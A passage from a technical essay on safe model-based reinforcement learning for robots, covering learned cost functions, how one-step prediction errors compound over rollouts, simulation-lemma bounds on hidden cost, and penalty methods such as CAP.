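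Reweighting also raises the value that the predictor reverts to far from its data, from 0.005 to 0.5. Kang and colleagues similarly recommend designing the loss so that a network's default output is the cautious one. But reweighting can't help if the dataset contains no violations to weight more heavily.

Someone then has to collect examples of failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Their world model turns camera images into a latent state, a set of numbers that summarizes the scene, and a classifier decides whether each latent state shows a spill. They recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 with random actions, 150 demonstrations without a spill and 150 in which the operator spilled sweets on purpose. Labelling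 took the lead author about two and a half hours, because it only required marking the frame where a spill began. The classifier's loss averages the errors on safe and failed frames separately, so the more common class can't dominate.

The full system overrides the robot's controller when it predicts that a spill is about to become unavoidable. With a controller prone to spilling, it cut the share of runs with a spill from about 73% to 26%, over 15 runs each, and three of the four remaining spills were a single sweet. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with some M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the dynamics model caused this failure, since the image features of the different bags looked similar. The result therefore doesn't show how well the classifier copes with unfamiliar failures. They acknowledge that the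 world model needs some unsafe data to predict unsafe outcomes. Collecting that data is acceptable when it means spilling a few handfuls of sweets, but usually not when it means driving a robot off a ledge.

Missing examples of harm lower the estimated danger, but a state can also look too dangerous if the training data lacks examples of escaping it. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data without any right turns, and their system then classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

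Simulators can provide examples of failures without real damage, and often the labels too, but only for hazards that the simulator reproduces. *OSIL* (2026) uses demonstrations instead, learning a cost model from trajectories that people marked as undesirable. It trains the model to give these trajectories a higher cost than unlabelled ones. This shows which trajectories are worse but not by how much, so the designer still needs a way to match the learned scale to a budget. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses labels for whole segments of behaviour, where one unsafe state makes the entire segment unsafe. The resulting cost function can err on the side of caution by marking a safe state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

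### Writing the cost by hand

For the painted strip, a designer could avoid learning the cost. A rule that assigns a cost of 1 whenever the robot is more than 5 metres along the line is correct at 5.3 metres, even if no robot has ever been there. The rule still needs an accurate map and a dynamics model that predicts the position correctly. Engineers often write collision limits this way, as a distance to an obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues used a classifier because nobody has a comparable formula for sweets falling out of a soft bag.

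A handwritten rule also covers only the hazards its designer thought of. Wang and colleagues distinguish unspecified hazards, which are missing from the criterion used to judge plans, from underestimated hazards, which the criterion includes but which look too small because the predicted state or cost is wrong. They attribute a failure to its earliest error. Under this rule, if a cost predictor outputs 0 in the strip because nobody recorded a violation there, that is a data failure, even though it first becomes visible in the predicted cost.

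A learned cost function outputs 0 both for hazards it underestimates and for hazards the labelling rules leave out, so the two can be hard to tell apart. One way to distinguish them is to show the person who labels the data a recording of the robot hitting a forklift. If the labelling rules count that step as unsafe, the predictor is underestimating the hazard and more examples will help. If the rules mention only the strip, the person will label the collision 0, and each further recording of a collision will train the predictor to output 0 more reliably.

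## How one-step errors grow over a prediction

Even a perfect cost function gives the wrong total if the dynamics model puts the robot in the wrong place. A model that misplaces the robot by a millimetre per step does very well in a one-step test. But in a rollout, each prediction becomes the next input, so every step after the first starts from a slightly wrong state. The error after 50 steps depends mainly on whether the model shrinks or enlarges these earlier errors.

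### A millimetre per step

Ignoring noise, taking action a in state s leads to the true next state f(s, a), and the model predicts f̂(s, a). Let eₜ be the distance between the predicted and true states after t steps of the same plan. Let ε be the model's largest one-step error when it starts from a true state, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states, given the same action.

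The rollout starts from the robot's actual state, so e₁ ≤ ε. At each later step,

eₜ₊₁ = |f̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)| ≤ |f̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − f̂(sₜ, aₜ)| + |f̂(sₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)| ≤ L·eₜ + ε.

The old error grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most ε. After two steps the total is at most ε(1 + L), after three steps ε(1 + L + L²), and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

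or simply Hε when L = 1. Venkatraman (2017) proves a version of this bound in a thesis on sequence prediction, along with an example in which the error really does grow exponentially. If a linear model has a slope above 1 and makes a single error at the first step, every later step multiplies that error by the slope.

Suppose ε is 1 mm and the designer keeps every planned path at least 10 cm from the painted strip.

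| L | Largest error after 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps | First step at which it can exceed 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 mm | 9 mm | 1 cm | never |
| 1 | 1 cm | 2.5 cm | 5 cm | 101 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 cm | 9.8 cm | 1.16 m | 26 |

At L = 0.9, the accumulated error is at most a tenth of the margin, no matter how long the rollout is. At L = 1, it can reach half the margin in 50 steps. At L = 1.1, it can reach nearly twelve times the margin in the same 50 steps, and the planner can no longer use the prediction to determine which side of the ledge the robot will be on.

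Reducing the one-step error helps much less when L is above 1. Halving ε to half a millimetre doubles the number of steps that fit within the margin from 100 to 200 at L = 1, but raises it only from 25 to 31 at L = 1.1.

A wheeled base on a flat floor has an L of about 1, because a position error neither fades nor grows on its own. A leaning stack of parcels has an L above 1, because a slightly larger lean makes it fall faster. L in the formula is a property of the learned model, so training the model to damp every difference would lower L, but it can also increase the one-step error. If the real stack multiplies a lean by 1.1 at each step and the model multiplies it by 0.9, the model turns a sideways displacement of 10 cm into 9 cm when the true value is 11 cm, giving a one-step error of 2 cm instead of 1 mm. Venkatraman adds that the predictions of strongly damped models settle at an average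 value, and that many real problems need a model close to the limit of stability.

### Why the errors are usually smaller than the bound

The bound assumes that every one-step error is as large as possible and pushes the prediction in the worst direction. If the errors were independent, with a typical size of 1 mm, the typical total after 50 steps at L = 1 would be 7 mm, compared with the bound of 5 cm. At L = 1.1 it would still be about 26 cm, because the earliest errors have been multiplied so many times that later ones cannot cancel them. Real errors are often similar from one step to the next, as Schneider found, so they cancel less than independent errors would.

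The bound also applies the largest stretching factor at every step, even if the model only stretches differences that much in a few states or directions. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, replace the inequality with an exact sum. In their formula, the error after H steps is

δ_H = Σⱼ Φⱼ (εⱼ + rⱼ),

where εⱼ is the new error at step j and Φⱼ is a product of matrices, one for each later step, that describe how the model transforms a small difference in its input. The remainder rⱼ comes from the curvature of the model and is at most proportional to the square of the error so far. For an existing image-based world model called LeWM, they rebuilt the rollout error from the one-step errors and the matrices alone. The rebuilt error was off by about 10% after 5 steps and about 49% after 20. Part of that discrepancy may come from earlier images that LeWM also uses as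 input and that the reconstruction left out.

Feedback also reduces the growth. A fixed action sequence doesn't correct drift, but a policy that steers back to a reference path corrects it in both the model and the real system, which brings the predicted and real paths closer together.

According to *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), model-based methods have a much worse reputation for compounding error in practice than methods that learn no dynamics model, but in theory their errors propagate no worse and sometimes better. Some of the theoretical bounds use differences in probability instead of distance and do not contain L, so exponential growth in distance does not settle how the two kinds of method compare.

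### When a millimetre decides what happens

Collisions can make the error larger than any sensible choice of L would suggest. If the robot clears the corner of a pallet by half a millimetre, it carries straight on. If it is a millimetre further over, it clips the corner and turns by 20 degrees, which puts it about 35 cm off its line a metre later. The error has grown from 1 mm to about 350 mm, so L is at least about 350 for that part of the path and the bound is useless. The same happens when a small error determines whether a wheel stays on the ledge or drops off it.

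More accurate predictions make these cases rarer, because fewer plans pass close enough to a corner for the error to matter, but the remaining cases are just as severe. If the predicted path clears the corner by more than the largest error accumulated so far, the real robot also clears it and the smooth bound still holds. A margin in the plan can therefore improve safety more than a further small gain in accuracy.

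Neural networks tend to replace a jump with a steep slope. Near the corner, such a model may predict a turn of 10 degrees, which never happens in reality. The next prediction starts from a heading the robot could not have, so there are no recordings of what follows.

### Which systems have the fastest growth

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grew while varying one property of the system at a time. Their main test used an artificial linear system with three state variables, whose *eigenvalue* they could set. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the system multiplies certain deviations at each step, so a system with eigenvalues below 1 in size is stable. They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100.

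Stability affected the error more than anything else Lambert and colleagues varied. In clearly stable systems, the error levelled off after a short initial period. It rose sharply as the eigenvalue approached 1, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast for the errors to be computed or plotted. This pattern matches the formula. The eigenvalue describes the real system and L describes the model, but an accurate model of an unstable system must also be unstable.

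More random noise in the dynamics made the predictions less accurate, but it did not make them diverge faster. Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 made the error grow faster at first. Lambert and colleagues traced this to the system's dynamics, which became less stable because each new variable fed into the others. When they limited that effect, the larger systems started with more error, but it grew no faster.

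In most of these experiments, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the linear system, a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural networks over long rollouts. This suggests that the error levelled off partly because stable systems stay near their resting point, where almost any forecast is roughly right.

The choice of model had a smaller and less consistent effect. Predicting the change in state instead of the state itself and combining several networks each helped on some simulated robots but not others, so the best model varied by robot. For a simulated arm, representing each joint angle by its sine and cosine helped, because an angle otherwise jumps from 360 degrees to 0.

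The study also used recordings from two physical robots. One was a 27-gram quadrotor on short flights that mostly ended in a loss of control. A model trained on data with fewer control steps per second was clearly more accurate at a given number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. The other was a four-legged robot with 52 state variables, whose command format changed whenever a foot touched or left the ground. This robot is the closest the study comes to covering contact events, but their effect was not separated from that of the large number of variables.

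### Training a model on its own mistakes

In ordinary training, a model's inputs are all recorded states, but in a rollout it also takes its own slightly wrong outputs as inputs. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, train the model on those outputs too, a method they call Data as Demonstrator. They fit a model, roll it out alongside each recorded trajectory, and pair each predicted state with the recorded state one step later. They add these pairs to the training data and fit the model again. After several rounds, they keep the model with the lowest error on validation trajectories.

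For example, a robot moves from 2.00 metres to 2.10 in a recording, but the model's rollout is at 2.03 when the recorded position is 2.00. The new training example has 2.03 as its input and 2.10 as its target. After a model learns from many such examples, its rollouts tend to return towards the recorded path, which has much the same effect as lowering L.

Venkatraman's thesis reports tests of the method on simulated systems, with a tenth of the trajectories held out for testing. With a smooth regression model, the method reduced the error over whole trajectories by 45% for a pendulum, 57% for a cart and pole, and 43% for a helicopter held in a hover by an existing controller. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it reduced the error by 35% for the cart and pole but only 0.3% for the helicopter. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues,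 2016) extended the method to systems that take commands and used the resulting models to develop controllers for simulated and physical robots.

Under suitable assumptions, the thesis proves that the error of at least one model from the successive rounds grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The proof requires fresh trajectories in every round, whereas the experiments reused one batch. It also requires that some model fit the combined data well, which may be impossible because the added examples can contradict the real ones. For example, a robot that covers 10 cm per step moves from 2.03 metres to 2.13. If the model has learned 2.10 from an added example, it predicts that the robot will be 3 cm further from the ledge than it really will be. Other added examples err in the opposite direction, so the average error can look fine.

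*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) analyses Hallucinated Replay, a closely related method from 2014, and tests a new version in a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model predicts the next screen from the current one. It can predict everything perfectly except the movement of a bullseye in the middle position, because a single screen doesn't show which way that bullseye is going.

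This small gap made planning fail when the model was trained in the ordinary way. A misplaced bullseye produced a screen unlike any in the training data, the model made further errors on that screen, and after a few steps the targets disappeared from the rollout. After training on its own outputs, the model made the same mistakes about the bullseyes but recovered from them, and the planner learned a good policy. When the bullseyes stayed still, so that a perfect model was possible, ordinary training did better.

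Talvitie also proves that, in a deterministic world with actions fixed in advance, a model's error when predicting from its own outputs bounds the error in predicted reward more tightly than its one-step error does. An MPC plan is a fixed sequence of actions, and the proof also holds with a known cost in place of the reward.

Random events undermine the method. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails once and then stays put. Even a perfect model's simulated coin will land differently from the recorded one half the time. The correction then trains the model to predict that a coin lying on tails will turn to heads, or the reverse. A model that fits these corrections predicts that a settled coin changes sides half the time. On the loading dock, a model trained this way might predict that a person standing on one side of the robot will suddenly be on the other.

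Correcting a model's large errors can also change it in ways that cause larger ones. This happened when Talvitie used a single model for every step of the rollout. Performance rose at first and then collapsed as the training rollouts became longer, even though a perfect model was available. Using a separate model for each step prevented this, as did keeping the training rollouts short, but nobody had a principled way to choose their length.

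### Losses summed over several steps

A designer can also put the later predictions directly into the quantity that training minimizes. For a rollout of h steps, the *multi-step loss* is

α₁|ŝ₁ − s₁|² + α₂|ŝ₂ − s₂|² + … + α_h|ŝ_h − s_h|²,

where the weights α add up to 1. Data as Demonstrator treats each predicted state as a fixed input, but this method takes account of how a change to the model's parameters would alter the intermediate predictions too.

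Training a model with a multi-step loss makes the optimization harder. In a one-variable system where each state is 0.78 times the last, the state after two steps is about 0.61 times the starting value. A model with a factor of −0.78 predicts the second step just as well, although its first prediction has the wrong sign. In *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) use a system like this to show that the loss can have extra flat points where training may get stuck. Squared errors can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, so if all steps are weighted equally, the last few predictions may account for most of the loss.

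In return, the model may be less sensitive to sensor noise. In the same system, the variance of an estimate of the factor θ is about 1/(4θ²) times as large with the two-step data as with the one-step data. The ratio is about 0.4 at θ = 0.78, but when θ is below 0.5, the two-step estimate has the higher variance.

Benechehab and colleagues then trained neural networks on eight datasets from three simulated systems, with losses over 2, 3, 4 and 10 steps. On most of the datasets with added sensor noise, the multi-step losses improved average accuracy over the next 50 steps. But they barely improved control on the one dataset used to train a controller. Without noise, losses over 2 and 4 steps raised rewards slightly, and a loss over 10 steps did not. With noise, only a 10-step loss with weights tuned for reward raised rewards, and only marginally.

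In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare one-step and multi-step approaches for linear systems. When the sensors report the full state and the model has the right form, one-step training gives the lowest prediction error once there is plenty of data, and it often gives better control than training the same model on a multi-step loss. This advantage can reverse when the sensors miss part of the state or add noise.

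Suppose the robot's sideways offset shrinks by 1% per step, and sensor noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in the readings. Because part of any reading is noise, the best prediction of the next reading from the current one multiplies it by 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.79. Over a ten-step rollout, the model applies this factor ten times, which multiplies the original reading by about 0.10. But the noise in the original reading needs discounting only once, so the best ten-step factor is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.72. If the sensor reports an offset of 10 cm towards the ledge, the rollout predicts that 1 cm will remain after ten steps, while the best prediction is 7 cm. A multi-step loss would penalize this error directly. Giving the model several past readings would also reduce it.

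Multi-step losses are in regular use in 2026. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds one to a one-step loss. *Back on Track* (2026) uses a world model to return a robot to states from which its usual policy can finish the task, and trains that model on gradually longer rollouts of its own predictions.

The form of the model can affect whether such a loss helps. Zhang and colleagues trained LeWM and a simpler model of their own, SALT, on four simulated tasks, including pushing a block and moving a cube with a robot arm. SALT predicts the next state by applying a linear function to the current state and adding an offset. The action determines both the function and the offset, so how an error grows depends only on the actions.

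| Training loss | LeWM, average success | SALT, average success |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Five steps, fed back | 77.8% | 92.7% |

The same change in the loss raised success by 8 points for one model and lowered it by 5 for the other. Only one trained model of each kind was evaluated per task, so random variation in training may explain some of the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a multi-step loss always improves planning.

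### Predicting the result of a whole plan

A model that predicts each future state directly from the starting state and the planned actions never takes its own predictions as input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, train H separate functions to do this. The first predicts the state after one action, the second the state after two, and so on, and the loss for each is its error at that step. Their bounds on the error in total reward include a term for how well each function fits the data. For rollouts of eight steps, that term is multiplied by 28 with a one-step model and by 7 with the direct functions.

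In three simulated control tasks, agents that used the direct model to estimate future reward did as well as or better than those that used a one-step model. Predictions ran up to eight steps ahead, and results were averaged over 100 runs. The direct model was also more accurate at the longer horizons. Training it took H times as much computation, but total running time never doubled.

The larger drawback of a direct model is that it needs more data. With four possible actions there are 65,536 sequences of eight, and the recordings will contain few of them. A one-step model can predict an unfamiliar sequence by combining familiar steps, but a direct model has to generalize from other sequences. Somalwar and colleagues find the same trade-off in linear systems, where a direct model has more parameters at longer horizons and may need more data. *Zhengrong* (2026), an image-based planner, makes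 direct predictions for several future times but uses one function for all of them. It is also trained to make a prediction restarted from an intermediate point agree with the original.

Direct models trained on squared error can also mispredict cost when the outcome is uncertain, because predicting the average outcome minimizes squared error. Suppose that in 80% of recordings of a plan the robot stops 20 cm short of the painted strip, and in the other 20% it skids and ends up 30 cm inside. The average position is 10 cm short of the strip, so the model predicts a cost of 0, although the true expected cost at that step is 0.2. One-step training and multi-step losses can produce the same error, but uncertainty usually grows with the horizon.

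Averaging also blurs predicted images. In Venkatraman's tests on video of a fireplace, the ordinary one-step model's predictions had faded into the average frame by about halfway through. Data as Demonstrator gave sharper images because its corrections pulled the rollouts away from the average.

A model that generates possible outcomes instead of averaging them can represent the skid and the safe stop as separate outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a *diffusion* world model, which starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a plausible sequence of future states. It produces the whole sequence at once, and in tests on standard offline datasets it accumulated less error than one-step models. The planner still has to draw enough samples for the skid to appear. If one outcome in five is a skid, five samples will include no skid about a third of the time.

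### Low average error and the chosen plan

When errors grow more slowly, they vary less between plans at step 50, so an optimizer has less to exploit. But all these methods reduce an average error, taken over recorded action sequences or some other set that the designer chose. Suppose a model predicts the final position to within 1 cm for 99% of plans, and for the remaining 1% puts the robot half a metre too far from the ledge. Its average error is at most about 1.5 cm. If the faulty predictions are scattered at random, a planner that scores 300 plans has a 95% chance of including at least one. The false half metre of clearance also makes a short route along the ledge appear to fit the budget.

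The results for LeWM and SALT confirm that average error is a poor predictor of planning success. SALT's one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times as high as LeWM's, but SALT succeeded more often on every task. Error over whole rollouts did not explain the difference either. On the cube-moving task, the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the range Zhang and colleagues tested, but SALT succeeded in 94% of episodes and LeWM in 67%.

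In a separate comparison on that task, some failed episodes included a jump of more than fivefold in the model's estimate of the remaining distance to the goal when it received an image of the actual result. The plan had looked good until the robot carried it out. This happened in 35 of 150 episodes with LeWM and 3 of 150 with SALT. SALT failed in another 6 episodes without such a jump, so an alarm based on this measure would have missed most of its failures. The task had no safety cost, and a planner exploiting the model's errors is only one possible cause of a jump.

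To know whether a model is accurate enough for a safety limit, an engineer has to measure the model's error on the plans the planner selects, in a setting where a violation does no harm. A careful operator's recordings can't substitute for this test because the operator never carried out those plans.

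## Bounds on the cost a model can hide

Given a limit on a model's error at each step, the *simulation lemma* bounds the error in its predicted total cost. This bound holds for every policy, including whichever one an optimizer picks, so exploiting the model cannot hide more cost than the bound allows. But over an effective horizon of 100 steps, even a 1% error per step allows a hidden cost far larger than most budgets.

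### From one step to the total

The lemma measures one-step error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real dynamics assign to the same event. If the robot has a 2% chance of skidding into the painted strip on its next step and the model predicts 1%, the distance is at least 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Assume that every cost lies between 0 and 1 and, for now, that the cost predictor is exact.

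In one step, the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. Being in the wrong state changes the remaining cost by at most 1/(1 − γ), the total for a robot that pays 1 at every step. One step's mistake therefore adds at most γδ/(1 − γ) to the error. The model can repeat the mistake at every step, and the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

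The effective horizon appears twice in the bound because a longer horizon allows more model errors and gives each error more time to add cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.90, and the largest possible cost is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the largest possible cost is 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing.

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to analyse exploration. In their version, if the error in each transition probability is small enough, the total reward the model predicts for any policy is within a chosen ε of the true total. The formula with the squared horizon came later, and papers such as *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) still quote it.

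### The tight bound

The squared formula is looser than it needs to be. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that in the usual proof, the share of probability the model misplaces can grow by δ at every step without limit. At δ = 0.01, the share would reach 200% after 200 steps, although it can't exceed 100%.

They instead track the *overlap*, the probability that the predicted and true state distributions have in common. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap remains after each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With δ = 0.01, at least 13% remains after 200 steps, so the model has misplaced at most 87% of the probability.

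The overlapping part costs the same in the model and in reality. For the rest, the worst case is that the real robot pays 1 while the model predicts 0. Adding this up over all steps gives

C(π) − Ĉ(π) ≤ Σₜ γᵗ[1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and about 49.7 at γ = 0.99. The second value is about half the old one but still very large.

No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that reaches this one exactly. Their example concerns reward, but the same construction can be applied to cost at the loading dock. In the model, a robot driving beside the strip stays clear of it forever, so the predicted cost is 0. On the real dock, the robot has a 1% chance at each step of sliding into the strip, and once there it never gets out. The one-step error is exactly 0.01, and the true cost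 is 49.7. With a budget of 25, the planner would accept this plan even though its true cost is almost twice the budget.

If the cost predictor can be off by up to 0.05 per step, the tight bound rises from 49.7 to 52.3. The older lemma adds 0.05 × 100 = 5. The tight bound adds about half that because it already assigns the maximum cost to the misplaced part, so a wrong cost prediction there cannot raise the bound further.

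Lobel and Parr also give a bound for undiscounted plans of fixed length, which suits MPC. Over H steps, the hidden cost is at most H − [1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ]/δ. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.44 for a 10-step plan and 10.5 for a 50-step plan.

### Leaving a margin

Call the bound B. Since the true cost is at most Ĉ(π) + B, a designer can guarantee C(π) ≤ d by demanding

Ĉ(π) ≤ d − B.

For a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99, the rule works out as follows.

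| Largest one-step error δ | Simulation lemma | Tight bound | Highest predicted cost allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 24.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.003 | 29.7 | 22.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | none |

The two bounds nearly agree when the error is small, so the tighter one helps mainly when the safety margin is already large. At δ = 0.003, the tighter bound leaves a little usable budget, while the older lemma leaves none. At δ = 0.01, even a plan with a predicted cost of zero fails the safety check.

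*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) builds a full learning algorithm on a margin of this kind. Its *constrained simulation lemma* extends Kearns and Singh's result to costs. If the model's estimates of rewards, costs and transition probabilities are accurate enough, its predicted cost for any policy is within ε of the true cost. The agent also truncates its rollouts after a finite number of steps, chosen so that the omitted steps add at most another ε to the cost. A policy whose predicted cost is at most d − 2ε therefore has a true cost of at most d, with high probability.

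The margin also excludes some safe policies. Bossens and Bishop show that a policy is sure to pass the test only if its true cost is at most d − 3ε. A policy whose true cost is between d − 3ε and d is safe but may fail because the model overestimates its cost.

This applies only in *known* states, which the agent has visited often enough to trust its estimates. Elsewhere the agent assumes the worst and relies on a separate escape policy to return to known states, which also uses up budget. In the paper's worked example, the budget d is 25 and ε is 1. Of that budget, 13 is reserved for trips into unknown states and the recovery afterwards, and 2 for the margin, so a policy in known states must have a predicted cost of at most 10.

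The number of visits to a state that the theorem requires grows polynomially, as (STG/ε)⁴, where S is the number of states, T the length of the rollout and G the largest possible total. The worked example has T = 196 and G = 50. With those values, 64 states and ε = 1, the expression comes to about 10²³, which is more data than any robot could collect, even before including the constants that the proof leaves unspecified.

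### Error where the policy goes

A single δ for the whole world is wasteful if the model is bad only in places the robot never visits. The lemma has an exact form that takes this into account, which Jamieson presents in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning. Written for costs, it says that

C(π) − Ĉ(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × the average of [E V(s′) under T − E V(s′) under T̂],

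where V(s′) is the true remaining cost from the next state. The average runs over the policy's *occupancy* in the model, meaning the share of discounted time it spends in each state-action pair there. An error at one step therefore matters only as far as the policy visits the place in the model and the error changes what comes afterwards.

Ma and colleagues turn this into a bound on cost. They allow several ways of measuring the error. With total variation and costs between 0 and 1, their result becomes

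C(π) − Ĉ(π) ≤ γδ̄/(1 − γ)²,

which is the simulation lemma again, except that δ̄ is now the average error over the policy's occupancy in the model. The designer can compute that occupancy without running the robot.

The optimizer chooses the policy, and the policy determines δ̄. Suppose δ is 0.001 on the well-recorded part of the dock and 0.3 beside the ledge. At γ = 0.99, the hidden cost is at most 9.9 for a policy that never goes near the ledge. A policy that spends 2% of its time there has an average error of about 0.007, and its hidden cost can be up to 69. An optimizer that uses only predicted reward and predicted cost doesn't take this difference into account.

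Ma and colleagues give it one by charging for the error. In the total-variation case, the charge raises the cost of each step to

c(s, a) + γδ(s, a)/(1 − γ).

Any policy that stays within budget on this inflated cost also stays within budget in the real environment. But the inflation is large. At γ = 0.99, a step with a 1% error adds an extra 0.99 to the cost, almost as much as a step inside the strip.

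For a world with finitely many states and actions, they also prove how large the charge must be when the designer has only visit counts to go on. They replace the unknown δ(s, a) with

√( |S| ln(4|S||A|/p) / 8n ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of recorded visits to that state-action pair, and p is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. In an 8 × 8 gridworld with four actions and p = 0.05, getting this down to 0.01 takes about 790,000 visits to each of the 256 pairs. Their own gridworld experiment collected 15,000 steps in all. Spread evenly, that is 59 visits per pair, for which the formula gives 1.16, although total variation can never exceed 1. They concede that the proven penalty can be so large that no policy satisfies the limit.

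### Testing a tuned penalty

The practical algorithm, Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), keeps the form of the penalty but not its proven size. In the gridworld, the penalty is κ/√n, where κ is an adjustable weight. The algorithm starts with a high κ and halves it until at least one policy satisfies the limit. After each round, it compares the real cost with the limit and raises κ if the cost was above the limit or lowers it if the cost was below.

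Ma and colleagues ran CAP on 100 randomly generated gridworlds in which a fifth of all moves slip in a random direction. Each run had 30 training rounds, and CAP never broke the cost limit. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke it. Fixed penalties fell in between, from 6.0 violations with the weakest to 0.7 with the strongest. CAP's final reward averaged 0.494, only slightly below the 0.50 reached without the penalty.

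The result is better evidence for the tuning rule than for the theorem, which Ma and colleagues take it to support, because the theorem covers a penalty that they did not use. The absence of recorded violations also seems inconsistent with their appendix, where they explain an unusually high reward in the first round by saying that CAP may start with a policy that breaks the limit.

They then moved to two harder tasks, using neural networks as models and an MPC planner. HalfCheetah is the running task with the speed-related cost limit of 152 mentioned earlier. In Car-Racing, the agent drives from images and incurs a cost of 1 whenever a wheel skids, and the cost limit is 0. Visit counts are uninformative in these tasks, so the penalty uses the spread of the networks' predictions in HalfCheetah and their disagreement in Car-Racing. PPO, which does not account for cost, and the constrained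 methods PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS all work without learning a dynamics model. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

| Task | Method | Final reward | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (limit 152) | PPO | 2,791 | 296.9 | 378 of 1,000 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 of 1,000 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,591 | 160.2 | 203 of 1,000 |
| | Planner without penalty | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80 of 100 |
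| | CAP | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 of 100 |
| Car-Racing (limit 0) | PPO | 32.7 | 52.0 | 975 of 1,000 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |
| | FOCOPS | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |
| | Planner without penalty | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 of 200 |
| | CAP | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |

The total violation counts favor CAP because the three model-free methods trained for ten times as many steps in HalfCheetah and five times as many in Car-Racing. Comparing the methods after the same number of steps is also inconclusive. After 100,000 steps of HalfCheetah, the model-free methods had no violations, but only because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to violate the constraint. After 200,000 steps of Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian had already committed all 101 of its violations, not many more than CAP's 93, and had settled on a policy of standing still.

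The fairer comparison is with the same planner without the penalty, because it had the same number of steps and the same kind of model. Adding the penalty cut violations from 80 to 1.7 in HalfCheetah and from 184 to 93 in Car-Racing. In Car-Racing, however, almost half the episodes still included a skid, and the final average cost of 0.4 was still over a limit of zero.

Fixing κ at 1 was safer than tuning it, with no violations in HalfCheetah and 30 in Car-Racing, but it earned rewards of only 1,093 and 6.2. With κ fixed at 10, the HalfCheetah runner barely moved. CAP's advantage is that it finds a workable compromise without a manual search. Because it tunes κ using real costs, including those from real violations, it needs an environment where a few violations are tolerable.

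### Can anyone supply δ?

The bounds require the largest error, or at least the true error at every state the policy visits in the model. A validation score provides neither, because it averages error over recorded states. The true discrepancy between a simulator and reality is infeasible to estimate, according to As and colleagues, who use the disagreement among several simulators instead. This disagreement is a sensible proxy, but it can be small where all the simulators make the same mistake.

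To certify the patch of floor beside the strip, the engineer can test how often the robot slips there. If it drives 300 steps without a slip, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the chance of a slip is below 1% per step. But a plan with a predicted cost of 20 and a budget of 25 needs δ below about 0.0005 at γ = 0.99, which takes around 5,600 steps without a slip to establish. This test checks for only one kind of error in one place.

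Total variation is also an awkward measure for robots. A model that predicts an exact position and misses by a millimetre is at distance 1 from the truth, the same as a model that misses by a metre. Bounds based on physical distance avoid this, including one for simulators by As and colleagues. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives such a bound for deterministic systems, under the condition

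γL(1 + K) < 1,

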